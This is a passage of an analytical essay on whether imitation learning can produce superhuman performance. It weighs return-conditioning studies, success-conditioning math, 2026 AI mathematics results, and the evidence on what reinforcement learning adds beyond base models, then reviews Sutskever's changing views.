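These tests are only weak evidence against Sutskever. Every persona described a kind of person who exists, and the standard instructions already described each model as "a very intelligent assistant". The models had also been trained further to give good answers, so the personas may have had little unused ability to bring out. Still, the pattern resembles that in Karvonen's normal chess games, where lowering the skill setting made play much worse and raising it had very little effect. A description can easily make a model perform below its ability, but there is no sign here that it can raise performance beyond that ability.

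### Asking for a higher score than any in the data

Games allow a stricter test, because a prompt can specify a score that nobody in the data achieved. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, a reader called titotal argued that a model trained on human chess would learn to play like Magnus Carlsen at his best, and would lose badly to Stockfish. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give the outcome first. A good enough predictor trained on games that name the winner before the moves could play at a superhuman level if its prompt began with the statement that White wins.

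*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) had already applied this principle. Its training records include, before each action, the number of points the player went on to earn. The user then asks for a score, and the network predicts the actions that go with it. In one task, a player has to pick up a key in one room to open a door two rooms later. Random play succeeds 3.1 per cent of the time. After training on 10,000 random games, the network succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time when the user asked for success, while plain imitation succeeded 1.6 per cent of the time. The network did far better than the average game in its training data, but a network that copied only the successful games did just as well, at 95.1 per cent, which suggests that asking for success mostly picked out behaviour already in the data.

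Chen and colleagues also asked for scores above the highest in the data. This worked to some extent on the Atari game Seaquest, and they concluded that the model is "sometimes capable of extrapolation". This is a real example of what premise 2 needs, but the model scored only 2.5 on a scale where random play is 0 and a professional gamer is 100, so it was extrapolating from very weak play.

Later work found that such requests are unreliable. In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a simulated walking robot did best on one data set when asked for 80 per cent of the highest recorded score, and on two others when asked for exactly the highest. It did worse when asked for more. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022), Brandfonbrener and colleagues used a maze in which reaching the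 goal meant joining the start of one recorded path to the end of another. The Decision Transformer failed completely. A simpler network passed an easy version, because its default route happened to lead somewhere useful, but failed a harder one. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) argues that if the requested score has to be one that occurs in the data, the result can't beat the best recorded attempt. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that training doesn't constrain what the network does when the requested score is far above those in the data.

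Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, explains much of this mathematically. Conditioning on success changes the probability of each action as follows:

new probability = old probability × (chance of success after that action ÷ overall chance of success)

An action that no source ever takes still has zero probability after conditioning on success. Russo proves that exact conditioning never lowers the success rate, but the increase may be tiny. If two options succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time and the sources choose each equally often, conditioning raises the success rate from 50 to 50.005 per cent.

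Asking for too high a payoff can lead to worse choices. Russo gives an example with one option that reliably pays about 0.9 and 99 that pay 0.5 on average but vary wildly. Asking for a fairly high payoff favours the reliable option, but asking for an extreme one favours the gambles, because only a lucky gamble pays that much. A prompt for the most successful investor in history could bring out reckless advice for the same reason.

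Luck matters less in writing a proof, because whether a proof is correct depends only on its words. Even if only one attempt in a million would be correct, exact conditioning on correctness would produce a correct proof every time. This is the strongest case for Shlomi's idea, and it shows that conditioning itself is not the limit. But the network must learn how each step changes the chance of success, and for problems that nobody has solved, it has no successes to learn from. Sutskever's version also relies on the label "wise", which human authors can apply wrongly.

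One way to get the missing examples is to have the model make many attempts, check them, and train it on those that succeed. Russo shows that if the model makes fresh attempts after every small update, this procedure is equivalent to a basic form of reinforcement learning.

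## How much of today's superhuman performance comes from imitation

According to premise 4, a model that imitated a wiser person would exceed real people to a decent degree. AI systems now exceed people in mathematics, at least. In mid-2025 the big news was that two companies' models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that by December 2026, AI systems and people relying heavily on them had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models.

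Another result involved less human help. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each on at most three variables. Checking every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. Many results in computer science relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in fewer than 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c above zero. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. A Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens with no human input, and the proof has passed a computer check.

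These results support the part of premise 4 that is about the world. Neither result needed a new experiment, so the obstacle for people must have been reasoning. But it doesn't follow that the models reason more wisely than the best mathematicians. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes results that OpenAI published earlier in October on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. The model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. It produced nothing publishable on about nine in ten of the problems it was given, but no mathematician could have attempted all 4,000.

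The physicist Matt von Hippel challenged AI companies to complete an enormous calculation in particle theory, deliberately choosing a problem where finding ideas was not the main difficulty. He reports in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026) that Claude completed it within about a month. Stamina may explain a result like this better than insight does.

### What developers have disclosed about training

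Sutskever proposed training a very good predictor and asking it what a wiser person would do. Developers now follow next-token prediction with a long stage of reinforcement learning, often on problems whose answers a computer can check. A model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it receives a grade. A checker can reward a correct proof that no human has ever written, so the objection that imitation can't exceed human ability doesn't apply to this stage.

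Confirming Sutskever's proposal would require a base model to produce something like the 3-SAT algorithm after a prompt describing a brilliant computer scientist. No developer has described any of the 2026 results as produced this way. Anthropic's provenance statement gives the date and the number of tokens and says there was no human input, but it doesn't explain how the company trained the model. OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of its proofs, according to Leech and colleagues, so outsiders can't check whether the remaining prompts asked the model to imitate a wiser person.

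### The case for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton would credit the second stage of training. They argued in 2025 that a system must learn from the consequences of its own actions to surpass people, and Sutton defended the same view on Patel's podcast that September. If nobody has written down a new idea, only trying it out can show that it works. Earlier programs that played Atari games and Go discovered new strategies and passed the human level by improving on their own play. This view would also explain why so many of the 2026 results are in mathematics, where answers can be easy to check.

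A related objection is that imitation captures a person at only one moment. Mathematicians who spend six months on a problem learn which approaches fail as they work, and invent concepts that make the next step easier, but their papers mostly record where they ended up. A model trained on those papers might reproduce what a wiser person would say on the first afternoon, but not what that person would have learned by the sixth month. In most current systems, the model's weights also stay fixed while it works.

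I think this objection is weaker than it sounds for problems that fit into text. A model can write down its failed attempts and read them back, so it can learn during a task without changing its weights. The Claude model wrote the equivalent of about ten million words on 3-SAT and found a previously unknown algorithm. But it may have learned to keep making progress for that long from reinforcement learning, which rewards persistence, rather than from imitation. The objection is also harder to answer for skills that people learn on the job and never write down.

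### The case for the base model

The opposing view is that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model do reliably what its base model could already do occasionally. Researchers test this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

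Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 99 per cent on the first problem but reduces it to zero on the second. The average score on a single attempt rises from 1 per cent to 49.5 per cent. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model has a 92 per cent chance of solving each one, while the trained model solves only the first. Training has made the model far more useful, but it can now solve fewer problems.

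In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on problems in maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions solved more problems on a single attempt, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths problems, the largest base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt score on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

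Faulty reasoning sometimes produces the right answer, which could inflate the base models' scores. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to 25 school-level problems that it rarely got right. For 24 of the problems, at least one solution used sound reasoning throughout.

They also tested a model trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. It solved more problems than its base model however many attempts they allowed. So in these experiments imitation extended what a model could do, and reinforcement learning didn't. But this model had a stronger one to copy, whereas nobody has Sutskever's wiser person to copy. DeepSeek-R1 was also itself a product of reinforcement learning.

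Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, got much of the same improvement from base models without further training. Their method resembles lowering the temperature, but it favours probable whole texts rather than probable individual tokens. In the earlier example, where the possible answers were Bern, Zurich and Zug, raising the probability of each first letter to the fourth power and rescaling reduces the chance of starting with B from 40 to 16 per cent. Doing the same to whole answers raises the chance of Bern from 40 to 61 per cent.

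A model can't list every possible text, so the software writes a draft, picks a random point in it and rewrites everything after that point. It then chooses between the two versions using a rule that favours the one with the higher probability under the base model. This uses about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, solved in one attempt.

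| Test | Base model | Low temperature | Karan and Du's method | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |

On MATH500, a low temperature alone gave two-thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning, and Karan and Du's method gave 87 per cent of it. Their method did better than reinforcement learning on programming, though the reinforcement learning had used only maths problems. This looks like the same mechanism that let the chess models outplay the people they had learned from. If it explains most of what reinforcement learning adds, imitation accounts for a lot of today's superhuman performance, but by cancelling out errors rather than by simulating a wiser person.

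### Evidence that reinforcement learning adds more

The sampling method no longer helps on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested it on the AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, it solved 16.7 per cent of the 2024 problems and 20.4 per cent of the 2025 ones. Always choosing the most probable token solved 20.0 and 23.3 per cent, and reinforcement learning raised this to 26.7 and 26.3 per cent.

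Reinforcement learning also helped when the model had several attempts at each problem. On 120 AIME problems, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 30 per cent within 16 attempts before the training and 40 per cent after it. This doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, because a base model may need more than 16 attempts to catch up, but it does show that the trained model was doing more than repeating one good answer.

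Zhang, Lu and colleagues then looked for the source of the gain. They let the base model write each solution but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most probable tokens differed. This changed about 4 per cent of the tokens and recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35 per cent. Although "Alright" doesn't describe a wiser person, this result gives some support to premise 3, because a one-word prompt brought out ability that the base model wasn't using.

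The other substitutions mattered more. When the base model began with "Alright" but then used its own most probable token at each point of disagreement, it recovered only about half of the gain. So the base model could do nearly all of the reasoning, but the trained model had to supply a few tokens that the base model would usually have got wrong.

Each side can find support in that result, and their positions become harder to tell apart when proofs are long. Suppose a proof depends on 100 decisions, and a base model gets each one right half the time. It can already do every step, but its chance of getting them all right is about 1 in 10³⁰. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate to 99 per cent per decision, the chance of a complete proof becomes 37 per cent. Training that only made the model more reliable at each step has then let it complete a proof that the base model would not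 have produced in any realistic number of attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution, so pass@k is informative only when k is a number of attempts that people could realistically run.

A model can't learn from rewards on problems it never solves. One solution is to train it on easier problems first. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on problems in a suitable order can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that more training or repeated interaction with an environment might change it.

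I suspect that imitation supplied most of the knowledge and individual reasoning steps behind the 2026 results, and that reinforcement learning made it possible to combine them into something new. But the evidence comes from small models and problems with known answers. Running the same test on the 3-SAT problem would require access to the base model behind Anthropic's result.

### Sutskever's position since 2025

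Sutskever had become more doubtful about next-token prediction by his second interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, in November 2025. He said that its training data was "very clearly finite". He did not believe that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and he expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out". He thought a system that could learn as well as a human was 5 to 20 years away. His 2023 argument had depended on a base network that was "smart enough", and he now doubted that more scale alone would produce one.

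His remarks about generalisation weaken premise 2 the most. He said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and that a 15-year-old who has seen a tiny fraction of their data knows less but understands it more deeply. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but will probably have a worse career than a student who did very well after 100 hours. If models transfer so little from one kind of programming to another, we have less reason to expect them to extrapolate from ordinary people to someone much wiser.

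He had also become less sure of part of premise 1. In 2023 he said that a good enough predictor could deduce people's feelings as well as their thoughts. In 2025 he described a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still solve puzzles but took hours to choose his socks. Sutskever took this to mean that emotions help people judge which choices are good, and he said it "may or may not be possible" to get that ability from next-token prediction. Wisdom surely depends on that kind of judgement, so a predictor that lacked it would model a wise person poorly.

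The snapshot objection also fits his later view of superintelligence. He told Patel that people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning. He described a superintelligence as being like a brilliant 15-year-old who is eager to work but still has to learn each job. In 2023, he had imagined a person who was already wiser and only needed to be asked.

Sutskever doesn't appear to have withdrawn the 2023 claim, and nothing he said in 2025 strictly contradicts it. That year he described text as the world "as projected by people", much as he had in 2023. His original claim was that a good enough predictor would surpass people, and he can consistently believe that while doubting that current methods will produce one.
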